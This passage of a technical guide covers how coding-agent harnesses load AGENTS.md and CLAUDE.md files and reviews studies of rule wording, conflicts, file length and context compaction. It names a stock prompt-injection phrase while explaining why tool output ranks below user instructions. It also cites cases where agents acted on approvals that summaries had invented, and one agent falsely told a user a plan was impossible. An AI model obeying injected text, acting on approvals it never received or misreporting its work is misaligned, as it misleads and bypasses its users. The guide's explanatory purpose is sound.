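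Sarajčić explains that, by default, Claude Code reads AGENTS.md only if the project has neither a CLAUDE.md nor a CLAUDE.local.md. Loading AGENTS.md alongside either file requires a change of settings. If a team relies on AGENTS.md alone and one developer adds a CLAUDE.local.md with private notes, that developer's agent may stop receiving the team's rules, while everyone else's still receives them.

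Szypowicz (2026), in *Claude Code reads AGENTS.md only when telemetry is on*, found another problem. Claude Code never loaded AGENTS.md for people who had turned off telemetry (the usage data that a program sends to its maker), and it didn't warn them. The code that loads the file first checked a switch on a remote server, and treated the feature as off if it couldn't reach the switch. Even with telemetry on, the first session in a new configuration only fetched the switch's value, which the next session then used. Szypowicz examined version 2.1.280, released within days of the original announcement, so later versions may behave differently.

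For a team whose members use several harnesses, the safest choice is still the old workaround of a CLAUDE.md that contains only the line "@AGENTS.md". Claude Code then loads the shared text through its ordinary import mechanism. Most repositories that have both files already use CLAUDE.md as a pointer like this.

Sarajčić objects to having agents share one instruction file, because planning, writing and reviewing a change are different jobs, and an instruction that suits the writer may mislead the reviewer. Sarajčić's own product, Kogen, gives each role separate instructions. This is a real limit of the format, since harnesses select instruction files by folder, not by the agent's job. It matters less for facts that every role needs, such as which command runs all the tests.

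### How Codex loads instruction files

Codex assembles its instructions once, at the start of a run. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, it starts with a personal file in "~/.codex", then goes from the project's root down to the working folder. It takes at most one file from each folder, checking for AGENTS.override.md, then AGENTS.md, then any other filenames the user has configured. It joins the files in the order it found them, with the most general first.

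Codex stops looking for AGENTS.md files at the working folder. If the parcel team's developer starts Codex at the root, the harness loads the root AGENTS.md but not the ones in "web" and "core". To load the rules for "web" at the start, the developer has to launch Codex in that folder. If a team moves its rules into subfolders because Claude Code loads those files on demand, colleagues who start Codex at the root may no longer get those rules.

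An override file replaces the ordinary AGENTS.md in the same folder, whereas Claude Code's local file adds to the shared one. OpenAI suggests using a personal override for temporary changes. If the user forgets to delete it, the agent keeps working without the usual instructions, and OpenAI lists a leftover override as one cause to check for when the wrong guidance appears.

Codex also stops adding project files when their combined size reaches 32 KiB, roughly 5,000 words of English, unless the user raises the limit. The median project's instructions have 818 words, so few teams will reach the limit. When a team does, Codex leaves out the files nearest the working folder, because it adds them last. Those files hold the most specific instructions, which OpenAI intends to take precedence. Claude Code, by comparison, loads any CLAUDE.md of up to 4 MiB in full.

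Instruction files can fail to load for many reasons, so it's worth checking which ones loaded. In Claude Code, the "/context" command lists the loaded files, and a hook can record each one with the time and the reason. Codex's session logs serve the same purpose. OpenAI also suggests asking Codex to summarise its instructions. Szypowicz did a neater version of this test by putting a made-up code word in an otherwise empty project's AGENTS.md and asking Claude Code for it. Logs are better evidence, since an agent with permission to read files might open AGENTS.md just to answer the question.

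### The message that carries the file

After collecting a project's rules, both harnesses put them in a user message, the same kind of message that carries the developer's requests, rather than in the system prompt. The system prompt comes at the start of the model's input and contains the harness maker's general instructions for how the agent should behave.

*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) describes the text that Claude Code and Codex add around an instruction file. Claude Code first tells the model that the instructions "OVERRIDE any default behavior" and that it must follow them "exactly as written". Codex uses a plainer heading with the project's location and wraps the file's text in INSTRUCTIONS tags. Both put the developer's personal file before the project's file in the same message.

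The kind of message matters because AI companies train models to follow system and user messages ahead of tool output, which includes the contents of any file or web page the agent opens. Without this ranking, someone could hide "ignore your previous instructions" in a web page and take control of an agent that visited it. Xu and Wu report that OpenAI's published rules for its models give tool output no authority of its own. They argue that the same ranking leads agents to follow an instruction file even when the existing code contradicts it.

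If they're right, the weight a model gives a rule depends partly on how the rule reaches it. The model would treat a line in AGENTS.md as an instruction, but the same line in a contributing guide that the agent happens to open as information. A developer can probably remove much of this difference by telling the agent to follow the guide. In SWE-CC, the agents read the single policy file with a tool, yet compliance improved, presumably because the task had told them to read it. An instruction file that points to a style guide should therefore tell the agent to follow the guide, not just mention it.

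### What "context, not enforced configuration" means

Anthropic says that Claude treats CLAUDE.md as "context, not enforced configuration". An instruction in the file to indent with two spaces makes that result more likely, but the model still has to follow it, whereas a formatter set to two spaces applies them every time.

Suppose the parcel team's only protection against accidental releases is the line "Never deploy to production" in CLAUDE.md. The harness puts this line in the model's input but doesn't check the model's commands against it. If the model produces a deployment command, the permission settings and any hooks determine whether it runs.

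Claude Code tells the model that it must follow the instruction file exactly, but this is itself more text and works only to the extent that the model complies. An organisation's central CLAUDE.md also depends on the model's compliance. Individual developers can't exclude that file, so every session on the computer receives it, but Anthropic still recommends using settings to block tools, commands and file access. It suggests the central file for matters such as code style and reminders about handling data.

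Developers can also add instructions to the system prompt with an option they must supply each time they start Claude Code. Anthropic considers this better suited to scripts than to everyday work. The option changes where the rule appears in the input but does not check whether the agent follows it.

### When instructions conflict

Large projects can easily end up with contradictory instructions, for example when the root file says to run "npm test" and a folder's own file says to run something else. OpenAI's *Best practices* for Codex says that the more specific file takes precedence, and OpenAI's guide to AGENTS.md explains that this is because files closer to the working folder appear later in the combined text.

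Claude Code also puts more specific files later, and Anthropic says that loading project rules after personal ones gives them higher priority. But Anthropic promises less, warning that Claude may choose arbitrarily between two contradictory rules. The warning is probably the better guide, since putting a rule later may influence the model but doesn't force it to prefer that rule. OpenAI's two guides cover only conflicts between files, not conflicts between a file and a developer's request.

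*Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) tested that kind of conflict in a small experiment. It used four pairs of incompatible style rules and placed the two rules of each pair in different parts of the agent's input: the system prompt, the project's instruction file, the user's request, a tool description or a skill description. It also ran each conflict with the rules swapped, to make sure that agents weren't simply choosing the rule they liked better. Nine models completed 916 runs, and one rule clearly won in 889 of them.

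The system prompt, the instruction file and the user's request tied for first place, with an average rank of 2.22 out of five. Tool descriptions came next at 3.78, and skill descriptions last at 4.56. Huang and colleagues also fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each place a strength *s* based on its wins and losses. The estimated chance that place *i* beats place *j* is

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ)))

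The instruction file had a strength of 0.65, the user's request 0.60, tool descriptions −0.53 and skill descriptions −1.29. The formula implies that a rule in the instruction file would beat the user's request about 51% of the time, a rule in a tool description about 76% of the time, and one in a skill description about 87% of the time.

The user's request comes after everything else in the prompt but only tied, so position in the prompt can't explain the ranking. OpenAI's claim about nested files could still be right, because Huang and colleagues never tested one instruction file against another, and order might matter between two files in the same message.

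The ranking is a tendency, and only six of the nine models matched it exactly. The models were older ones, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and all four conflicts concerned style. The user's request seems to carry more weight when more is at stake. In the study by Yang and colleagues, a ban on AI contributions in AGENTS.md almost never stopped an agent whose user had asked for a fix. An agent may therefore follow a project's style over its user's but still carry out a task that the project forbids.

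The low position of skill descriptions matters to teams that move rules into skills to save space, because an agent may follow the instruction file instead if the two conflict. In the larger part of the same study, however, agents followed rules in skill descriptions about as often as those in instruction files. When a team moves a rule, it should remove the old version from the instruction file so that the two versions can't conflict.

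It's safer to prevent a conflict between instruction files than to rely on a model to resolve it as intended. In OpenAI's example, the root file contains general instructions, and the payments folder has its own file that says to use "make test-payments" instead of "npm test". Because the local rule names the command it replaces, an agent that receives both files can tell which command to use. If the folder's file had said only to run "make test-payments", the agent might reasonably have run either command or both.

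## Wording a rule so that the agent keeps it

An agent may ignore a rule it has been given, and rewording the rule is the easiest thing a team can try. But it is hard to compare two wordings fairly using ordinary rules. If an agent told to "use descriptive names" chooses good names, it might have done so without the rule, and two reviewers could disagree about which names are good.

### The marker method

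Researchers avoid both problems by testing an artificial rule. They tell the agent to put a fixed comment, such as "# @tracked", in every function it writes or changes. After the session, a script finds those functions and counts how many have the comment.

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) explains why this works well. A function either has the comment or doesn't, so nobody has to judge quality. The rule applies to almost any programming task and is too simple for an agent to misunderstand. Agents also never add the comment unprompted. McMillan found none in 1,669 functions written without the instruction file. The marker is therefore a pure against-prior rule, and each comment is evidence that the agent followed the instruction.

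The method's simplicity also limits how well it represents real rules. An agent only has to remember the marker rule to keep it, whereas a rule about error handling also requires it to recognise the relevant cases and decide what to do in each. But real conventions usually have examples in the surrounding code that an agent can copy, and the marker has none. Compliance could therefore be higher or lower for real rules than for the marker, so the method is better for comparing two conditions than for predicting how often an agent will keep a particular project's rules.

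### Four wordings of one rule

Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, used the marker to compare four wordings. They took 86 programming tasks from 10 repositories that already had instruction files. They added the marker rule as the last line of each file and changed nothing else, so each wording had the same position and surroundings. They tested two models in Claude Code and two in another harness, qwen-code, and ran every task three times with each wording.

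The table gives shortened versions of the wordings and the compliance rate for each.

| Wording | Claude Opus 5 (Claude Code) | Claude Sonnet 5 (Claude Code) | gpt-oss-120b (qwen-code) | Qwen3-Coder-Next (qwen-code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: "Add the comment to every function you add or modify" | 78.0% | 71.6% | 6.7% | 1.3% |
| With a reason: the same, "because our code-audit system uses this marker" | 77.2% | 49.4% | 20.4% | 0.8% |
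| Conditional: "If you add or modify a function, add the comment" | 64.2% | 35.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Prohibition: "Never add or modify a function without the comment" | 70.7% | 17.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

These rates are percentages of sessions, and a session counted as compliant only if every function the agent had touched carried the marker. Tsuchida and colleagues left out the few sessions in which the agent changed no Python function. If an agent marks each function with probability *p*, independently of the others, it will mark all *n* functions in a session with probability *p*ⁿ. An agent that marks each function 95% of the time would therefore fully comply in only 77% of sessions with five functions. So the 78.0% for Opus 5 doesn't mean that it left 22% of its functions unmarked.

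The conditional wording did worse than the direct one with every model, and the difference was statistically significant for all but Qwen3-Coder-Next, which hardly ever complied. Otherwise the results depended heavily on the model. With Opus 5, the compliance rate for the prohibition didn't differ significantly from the rate for any other wording. With Sonnet 5, in the same harness, switching from the direct wording to the prohibition cut compliance from 71.6% to 17.3%. A team whose members use different models can't assume a wording that works for one will work for the rest.

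Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that an agent overlooks conditional rules more easily because it first has to judge whether its action meets the condition. The word "every" might also explain part of the gap. The direct wording and the one with a reason both refer to "every" function, while the other two refer to "a" function, and a single missed function made the whole session fail. The experiment can't settle this because it had only one text for each style, as Tsuchida and colleagues acknowledge. They also warn that tasks from the same repository resemble one another, so their significance tests may be too optimistic.

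A cautious reading is that a rule meant for every case should be a direct instruction that includes the word "every". This wording takes no extra effort, and it was the best or nearly the best for three of the four models. gpt-oss-120b complied more often when the rule came with a reason, but still in only about a fifth of sessions. No wording came close to making the two models in qwen-code follow the rule reliably. Tsuchida and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models or the harness caused this, because they didn't run either model in another harness.

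### Prohibitions and positive instructions

*Guardrails Beat Guidance* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends writing rules about what the agent must not do and being wary of telling it what to do, whereas the results above might lead a team to turn every "never" into a positive instruction. The paper also advises against spending much effort on wording, because "presence beats phrasing". However, the study measured how many bugs the agent fixed, not whether it followed the rules.

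Zhang and colleagues ran Claude Code with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, on 58 bugs from SWE-bench Verified. They chose bugs that the agent had fixed in one or two of three trial runs, so that instructions could either raise or lower its success rate. The agent fixed 50.0% of the bugs without any rules, and 63.8% with either a hand-written set of good practices or three instruction files picked at random from GitHub. Even with rules for the wrong kind of software, such as advice on web interfaces for Python bugs, it fixed 58.6%. The researchers suggest that almost any set of instructions leads the model to work more carefully.

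The evidence for this is weak. The agent did better with each of the seven sets of rules than with none, but no single difference was statistically significant. All seven comparisons also use the same set of runs without rules, so if those runs went unusually badly, every set of rules would look helpful. That may well have happened, because in a second experiment on the same 58 bugs, the agent fixed an average of 60.3% without rules over three rounds, which equals or beats its results with five of the seven sets. In a later test on 35 bugs, it fixed 65.7% with 18 hand-written rules and between 68.6% and 74.3% with none.

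The evidence for prohibitions comes from a test on those 35 bugs, in which Zhang and colleagues removed one of the 18 rules at a time and counted how many bugs the agent still fixed. It fixed seven fewer without "do not refactor unrelated code", three fewer without the ban on new dependencies, and two fewer without the ban on changing unrelated files. Four rules seemed to do harm, since the agent fixed more bugs without them. All four were positive instructions: read the existing tests, follow the code style, handle edge cases and preserve backward compatibility. The other 11 rules, including two prohibitions, made little difference.

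The evidence for this pattern is weak. Only the refactoring result was significant by itself, and Zhang and colleagues say it wouldn't remain significant after a strict correction for testing 18 rules. When they gave the agent one rule at a time, on 17 tasks it could normally solve, the ban on new dependencies was among the three rules associated with the most failures. The benchmark may also favour rules against refactoring, because its bugs usually need small changes.

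Even if the pattern is real, it doesn't contradict Tsuchida's low rates for prohibitions, because whether a rule helps an agent fix bugs is a separate question from how closely the agent follows it. For example, an agent can obey "Follow the existing code style" without passing more of the benchmark's tests, which check whether the program works and not how the code looks. A team may still want that rule even if it occasionally keeps the agent from fixing a bug.

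The two studies also tested different kinds of prohibition. An agent keeps the rule "do not refactor unrelated code" by leaving that code alone. Tsuchida's prohibition begins with "never", but the agent can keep it only by adding something, so it is a positive instruction written as a double negative. Its poor results are a reason to avoid that construction, but they are little evidence of how well ordinary bans work.

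The *Harness-IF* benchmark from the previous section covers more realistic rules. Huang and colleagues scored 12 models on 256 rules, counting each rule once per run. Agents kept prohibitions about as well as requirements. The violation rate was 23.8% for rules that required an action or set a minimum, and 20.8% for rules that forbade an action or set a maximum. Agents followed conditional rules slightly more often than plain commands (79.7% against 76.0%), the reverse of Tsuchida's result.

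Small differences here may mean nothing, because Huang and colleagues compared different rules, not different wordings of the same rule. An AI judge also took part in 86.8% of the verdicts, and switching to another judge changed many of them. Still, the results are a reason not to remove every condition. The condition in "Validate the settings whenever a configuration file changes" tells the agent when to act. Tsuchida's "if you add or modify a function" only specifies which functions the rule covers, so it can be replaced with "every function you add or modify" without losing anything.

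### Exact commands and paths

Anthropic advises developers to write instructions that are "concrete enough to verify", such as "Run `npm test` before committing" instead of "Test your changes". It says that Claude follows specific, concise instructions more consistently, but gives no measurements to support this.

The best evidence on this question concerns skills rather than instruction files. In *Agent Skill Evolution*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) searched the histories of public skills for lines maintainers had added that named an exact command, path or identifier. For each line, a language model wrote a request that needed the new rule but didn't mention it. The researchers then gave models either the old or the new version of the skill and checked whether the answer contained the named item.

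Across 300 such requests and 16 open-weight models, the new version raised the compliance rate, counted by answer, by an average of 41 percentage points. Nearly all of the gain came from rules that named a command or path the old version hadn't mentioned. For these, compliance started at about 5% and rose by 51 to 66 points, depending on the model. In one project, adding a rule to run "allium check" raised compliance from 7% to 99%. When the old version already contained the command or path, compliance started at 61% and rose by only 8 points. The higher starting rate explains some of that difference, because it left less room to rise. But many of these additions only restated an existing rule, for example by moving it from a table to a list, so repeating a rule probably does little.

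A model could pass this check by repeating a command it had just read. To measure this effect, Wang and colleagues gave four of the models a sentence that named the command without telling them to use it. The actual rule raised compliance by a further 15 points. Adding unrelated text of the same length had no detectable effect on compliance, though it may still help an agent fix bugs.

The effect was smaller when agents had to do the work instead of just answering. Across 80 tasks, four agents ran the required command, or used the required file or identifier, 23 percentage points more often with the new version. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 62% of tasks to 81%. The required item was always in the repository, so an agent could have found it without the rule. But even in tasks where one agent had seen the item while working with the old skill, the new rule raised that agent's rate by 19 points.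 An agent may see "make test" in a build file and still run "npm test" unless an instruction specifies which to use.

These results support part of Anthropic's advice. A rule is most useful when it gives the agent a command, path or name that its instructions don't already contain. But Wang and colleagues tested only exact rules, so they didn't compare a vague rule with an exact version of it. They also filtered out many prohibitions and conditional rules, which a simple text check can't score. Whether "Use 2-space indentation" works better than "Format code properly" probably depends on what the agent would have done without either. Exact wording isn't enough by itself. The marker rule specifies the comment's text and line, yet Qwen3-Coder-Next almost never followed it.

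Exact wording also makes it easier to check whether the agent followed a rule. It is easier to verify that the agent ran a named command than that it formatted code "properly", which nobody can say for certain. Most teams already write this way. In Zarzycki's census, models classified only 3.5% of directives as vague, although 40.5% of the repositories with instruction files had at least one vague directive.

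### Reasons and exceptions

Style guides explain their rules partly so that readers can tell when a rule doesn't apply. A programmer who knows why *PEP 8* limits line length, for example, can reasonably leave a long web address on one line, because splitting it would help nobody.

It's unclear whether reasons do the same for a model. In Tsuchida's experiment, adding a reason to the direct instruction made no real difference with Opus 5, lowered compliance by 22 points with Sonnet 5 and raised it by 14 points with gpt-oss-120b. The experiment tested one reason for one rule that had no exceptions, so it measured whether a reason makes an agent more obedient, which isn't the main purpose of reasons in a style guide. None of these studies tested whether an agent that knows the reason for a rule is better at recognising when to break it.

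Directives that lack a reason, roughly three quarters of those in real instruction files, are therefore not necessarily badly written. A team that knows the exceptions can state them in the rule, so the agent doesn't have to work them out. If the team can't predict them, a short reason is worth trying, because the agent has little else to help it recognize an exception.

### Rewriting a style-guide rule

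The parcel-tracking team has a rule to handle an error only where the code can do something useful about it, but the rule doesn't specify a place in the code or an action. The team's reviewers keep seeing code that returns an empty list after a failed database query, and the team can turn this mistake into a rule for agents in six steps.

1. **Start from the mistake.** The first draft is "Don't return an empty list when a database query fails." It covers much less than the original, but the agent no longer has to decide what counts as useful.

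2. **Give the agent something to do instead.** An agent could obey the first draft by returning "null", which would hide the failure just as well. The team wants the error to reach the request handler, which shows the customer a message. The second draft is "If a database query fails, let the error reach the caller."

3. **Name the place and remove the unnecessary condition.** All the team's queries are in one folder, so the rule becomes "Let database errors from every function in core/queries reach the caller." This follows Tsuchida's best general wording and gives the agent an exact path.

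4. **Add a ban on the shortcut.** The positive instruction now comes first, and a short prohibition after it rules out the mistake that reviewers keep seeing: "Do not catch them there and return an empty list or null."

5. **State the exceptions.** The function that suggests addresses while a customer types may return an empty list, because the customer can simply carry on typing. *AgentGuard* (2026), which describes a way to derive rules from agents' past mistakes, has a useful template for this. Each rule records when it applies, what the agent must not do, any exceptions, what to do instead, and the stage of the work at which it matters. The exceptions are there so that a ban on a shortcut doesn't also block legitimate work.

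6. **Decide what to do with the reason.** The team puts the reason, that an empty list misleads customers, in the style guide, where it helps people judge other cases. The agent doesn't need it for this rule, because the team has already named the only exception.

The finished rule, with a pointer to the full guidance, is:

> Let database errors from every function in core/queries reach the caller. Do not catch them there and return an empty list or null. The only exception is suggestAddresses, which may return an empty list. For all other error handling, read and follow docs/errors.md.

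The new version is longer and covers only a small part of what the original did, but it's much easier to check. A developer can disconnect the test database, call each function in the folder and see which ones hide the error. The team should run that check on a few ordinary tasks with both the old and the new wording, using every model its members use, since even Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 responded very differently to the same sentence.

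## Keeping rules in force in long sessions and large codebases

An agent that follows a rule on a few short trial tasks may still break it in everyday work, where the instruction file is longer, a session can last for hours and the repository may contain thousands of files. Any of these could be the cause, and each needs a different remedy. For example, shortening the file won't help if the harness dropped the rule when it summarised the session.

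### The length and layout of the file

McMillan used the marker rule to test whether the form of the instructions affects compliance. The test covered 1,650 Claude Code sessions, in which agents wrote or changed 16,050 functions. McMillan varied the length of CLAUDE.md, the position of the rule in it, the number of instruction files, and whether a second file contradicted the rule. Most sessions used Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a small template for building websites. The table shows the share of functions in those sessions that followed the rule.

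| What varied | Versions tested | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Length of CLAUDE.md | 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position in a 250-line file | Lines 2, 63, 128, 187 and 250 | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| Layout | One file; with AGENTS.md; with AGENTS.md and two subfolder files | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Contradicting rule in AGENTS.md | Absent, present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

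None of these differences was statistically significant once McMillan corrected for the number of comparisons. This could mean that there was no effect or that the experiment was too small to detect one. For length and contradiction, McMillan therefore calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the results fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. The results favored no effect by about 10 to 1 for length and 19 to 1 for contradiction. This is positive evidence of no effect, though only for files of up to 500 lines and for this one contradiction.

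McMillan did not detect an effect of position or layout. The experiment makes effects of more than about six points unlikely, but smaller ones remain possible. Compliance was 5.9 points lower with the rule on the last line than on line 2, and 6.0 points lower with the subfolder files than with a single file, but either gap could be due to chance. Moving an important rule to the top takes little effort, so a team may as well do it.

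The result for contradictions is surprising because Anthropic warns that Claude may choose arbitrarily between conflicting rules, which would have lowered compliance. But one of the two rules was more specific. It required an exact comment for an audit system, while the other called for clean functions with no comments inside them except documentation. Two equally specific rules, such as two different test commands, might well produce a different result.

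The task made a much bigger difference than the file. Agents marked 71.3% of functions when they built a new analytics page but 45.1% when they reorganised an existing sidebar, although both tasks involved a similar number of functions. The sidebar was the only task that changed existing code, and it differed from the analytics page in other ways too, so the gap doesn't establish that agents neglect rules when they change old code. A team testing a rule should at least try it on several kinds of task.

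### Anthropic's 200-line limit

Anthropic recommends keeping each CLAUDE.md under 200 lines, because longer files use more context and "reduce adherence". Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) explains that the files get so long because every team in a shared repository adds its own instructions and nobody deletes any.

McMillan's results don't support the claim about adherence, at least up to 500 lines. Agents followed the marker rule slightly more often with 500-line files than with 25-line files. Anthropic publishes no measurements with its advice, though its staff may have seen failures with much longer files or harder rules.

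The two can also both be right, because McMillan measured compliance with only one rule. The other lines covered topics common in real instruction files, but the agents could have ignored all of them without affecting the result. A long file might leave each rule about as effective as before and still make an agent much less likely to follow all of them.

### Many rules at once

Researchers have studied that problem mostly by having models write essays and reports. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz et al., 2025) introduced IFScale, a test in which a model writes a business report that must include up to 500 specified words. When given all 500, the best of 20 models included 68% of them.

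That result is out of date. Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, repeated the test with newer models in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026). The newer models included all 500 words, so Arize lengthened the list to find their limits. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to miss words at about 750, while GPT-5.5 still included 99% of 5,000.

*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) reports much worse results with a more varied set of rules. Five models wrote short essays under 10 to 160 rules at once. Five of the rules set the length, number of paragraphs, first word and closing sentence, and banned exclamation marks. The rest required or banned particular words. Claude Sonnet 5 kept every rule in 93.8% of essays with 10 rules, 75.0% with 20 and 23.8% with 40. With 80 rules, it never kept them all, and no other model did so in more than 2% of essays.

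Arize reports the share of rules that a model followed, whereas Eliav reports the share of essays with no mistakes. With 80 rules, a model that follows each one 95% of the time would write a flawless essay in only about 1.7% of attempts. The rules in Eliav's test may also have interfered with one another, since an essay of fixed length has less spare room as the list of required words grows. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) found that tension between instructions is an important reason why performance falls as the number of instructions rises.

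Zarzycki's census found an average of about 57 statements per repository, roughly half of them rules. That is within the range where Eliav's models began to miss rules, but a coding task seldom involves every rule at once. An agent fixing a database query can ignore the rules on release notes, whereas every rule in Eliav's test applied to the same short essay. A file with 80 rules is therefore more workable than Eliav's figures suggest.

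The number of rules that apply to the same change matters more than the total number of rules. If ten apply and the agent follows each 95% of the time, only about 60% of its changes will be free of violations. Adding a rule that applies to every function lowers this figure much more than adding one that seldom applies.

*AGENTIF* (2025), an older benchmark, used more realistic instructions, taken from real agent applications. They averaged 1,723 words and about 12 constraints each. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reports that even the best model tested fully followed fewer than 30% of these instructions. Current models would probably do better, but the result shows that including a word in a report is an unusually easy instruction to follow.

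Eliav also found that Markdown headings and bullets, which Anthropic recommends, had no consistent advantage over plain text. But Gemini Flash did much worse with 40 or more rules when they were in paragraphs or a table, so a list is safer for a team that uses several models.

### OpenAI's large file and its replacement

One of OpenAI's own teams tried a large instruction file and gave it up. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, describes an internal product for which Codex wrote all the code, tests and documentation. Three engineers, later seven, directed the work. They started with an empty repository in August 2025 and had about a million lines five months later, after roughly 1,500 merged changes. (This is a different repository from that of Codex itself, whose developers later deleted their AGENTS.md.)

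The team began with "one big AGENTS.md", and Lopopolo gives four reasons why it failed:

- It took up space that the agent needed for the task, the code and the relevant documents.
- So many things were marked as important that agents stopped looking for the right guidance and imitated whatever code was nearby.
- Rules went out of date, and agents couldn't tell which ones still applied.
- The team couldn't easily write a program to check whether one long block of text was complete and current.

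The engineers replaced it with an AGENTS.md of roughly 100 lines that serves as a table of contents for a "docs" folder, which has documents on topics such as design, security, reliability and the user interface. An agent starts with the short file and opens the others when its task requires them. The folder also contains plans for larger pieces of work, with a log of progress and decisions, so a new session can continue where an earlier one stopped.

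This account comes from the people who built the system, at a company that sells the agent they used. Lopopolo doesn't give the length of the original file or any compliance rates from before and after the change. The team also built custom linters, so any improvement may be partly due to those. Two of the four reasons concern maintenance, which would be a problem even if agents followed every line.

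The account is compatible with McMillan's results because the abandoned file may have been far longer than 500 lines. It is good evidence that a short map can work in a large project, but weaker evidence that a moderately long file can't.

The agent may not open a document that the map points to, so rules that apply to nearly every task still belong in the short file.

### Over the course of a session

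In McMillan's data, the strongest effect of the session was that the agent became less likely to add the marker as it wrote more code. The odds fell by an average of 5.6% with each additional function.

Odds are the chance of keeping the rule divided by the chance of breaking it. Suppose an agent keeps a rule 90% of the time at first. Its odds are 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. After 15 further functions, they are

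9 × 0.944¹⁵ ≈ 3.8

which corresponds to a compliance rate of 3.8 / 4.8, or about 79%. The 90% is only an illustration, as the rates in McMillan's main experiment were between 60% and 68%.

The average covers large differences between tasks. McMillan could measure the trend in three of the five tasks, because the other two needed only one or two functions. The table applies each task's trend to a starting rate of 90%.

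| Task | Change in odds per function | Rate after 15 further functions |
|---|---|---|
| Add a login system | +0.5% (not significant) | 91% |
| Reorganise the sidebar | −4.5% | 82% |
| Build the analytics page | −16.9% | 36% |

Compliance also declined unevenly within tasks. On the analytics page, agents marked 98% of the functions in components (reusable parts of a page) when these were among the first three functions they wrote, 66% when they were among the fourth to fifteenth, and 14% when they were among the sixteenth to twenty-third. In files that defined whole pages and layouts, compliance stayed high throughout. In the login task, compliance in components fell and then recovered.

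These figures shouldn't be extended to longer sessions. The median session in this analysis had 18 functions and the longest had 81, and continuing the average trend for another 100 functions would reduce a 90% rate to below 3%. McMillan hadn't set out to test for the pattern but noticed it while examining the results, and recommends that someone else repeat the experiment. The pattern also appeared, in the same direction, with Claude Opus 4.6 and in a second codebase.

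The cause is unknown. The agent left out at least one marker in 756 of the 1,150 main sessions. The first omission typically came at the fourth function, which is early for an agent to have lost track of a rule in a long session. Agents still marked 55% of the functions after their first omission, so they hadn't stopped following the rule entirely. The average may combine sessions that started badly with sessions that got worse over time.

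Each of McMillan's sessions had a single request, whereas developers often send dozens. Tests of long conversations also show models following instructions less reliably over time. Kutomanov describes SEQUOR, a benchmark in which models have to follow constraints on style, language and format over 50 turns. Accuracy fell by more than 11% between the first turn and the last with one constraint, and by more than 38% with several. The conversations weren't about code, and an AI judge scored them.

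Reminders probably help agents keep following rules. In an older test that Kutomanov reviews, repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised compliance by 22.3 points. McMillan suggests using hooks to repeat a rule during the session, but didn't test this. Starting a new session for each task is simpler, and it puts the instruction file back at the start of a nearly empty context window.

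### When the harness summarises the session

A long enough session fills the context window. The harness then replaces most of the earlier conversation with a summary, which the model usually writes, and the agent continues from there. Developers call this compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that most harnesses do it automatically when the context window is 90–95% full.

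Whether a rule survives depends on where it came from. In Claude Code, Anthropic's documentation gives these outcomes:

| Where the rule is | What happens after compaction |
|---|---|
| CLAUDE.md at the root | The harness reads it from disk again |
| Rule file that applies to all paths | The harness adds it again |
| CLAUDE.md in a subfolder, or a path-scoped rule | The full text is gone until the agent next opens a matching file |
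| Skill that the agent has used | The harness restores it up to a size limit, cutting the end of long skills and dropping the oldest |
| Text added to the system prompt | It stays in place |
| Developer's message in the conversation | It survives only if the summary includes it |

Suppose a developer on the parcel-tracking team asks an agent to rework the courier code and adds, "Don't change the database schema on this branch." Two hours later, the harness compacts the session into a summary. It reloads the team's permanent rules from the root CLAUDE.md word for word, but the schema rule stays in context only if the model included it in the summary.

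Salle and colleagues found that summaries are worst at preserving this kind of instruction. In 44 real sessions between developers and agents, the summaries retained about 81% of users' constraints. They lost 35.9% of the instructions about how to work, such as "don't change the schema", but only 6.2% of those about what to build, such as "add support for a second courier".

Losses accumulate with each summary. Salle and colleagues also asked agents to recreate a program from scratch, with three rules in the opening message: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that each summary is based on the previous one, so it can only lose more of the original conversation.

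An agent that has lost a rule won't necessarily break it, since the agent might not have copied the program even if there had been no rule. On most of the tests, compacting the conversation more often made little difference to how well the agents did the work, because they could recover their progress from the files they had written. They couldn't recover the rules this way, because the rules existed only in the conversation.

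Summaries can add errors as well as leave things out. *Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) cites research in which summaries contained approvals that the user had never given, and agents acted on those approvals. The paper's own experiment started from a session in which an agent had chosen a way to do what the user wanted. After compaction, the agent built a workaround instead and wrongly told the user that the original plan was impossible.

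Woolford and Suzuki replayed that session from just before the compaction. Without compaction, the agent continued with its plan in all 15 runs. They also compared three ways of compacting, with 35 runs each. Their method, which keeps the user's messages and the agent's visible replies word for word, preserved the plan about twice as often as the standard summary or another popular tool. The test covered a single case, mainly used a small model running on a local computer, and concerned a plan rather than a rule. Still, it suggests that keeping the exact words of a conversation preserves something that is lost in a summary.

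Any instruction from the conversation that has to last should go into a file. The parcel team's developer could add the schema rule to CLAUDE.local.md, which Claude Code also rereads after compaction, and delete it when the branch is finished. Developers who start compaction themselves can also say what the summary should focus on. If a rule in a subfolder must always apply, Anthropic recommends moving it to the root file or removing its path restriction. This gives up some of the space the team saved by putting the rule in the subfolder.

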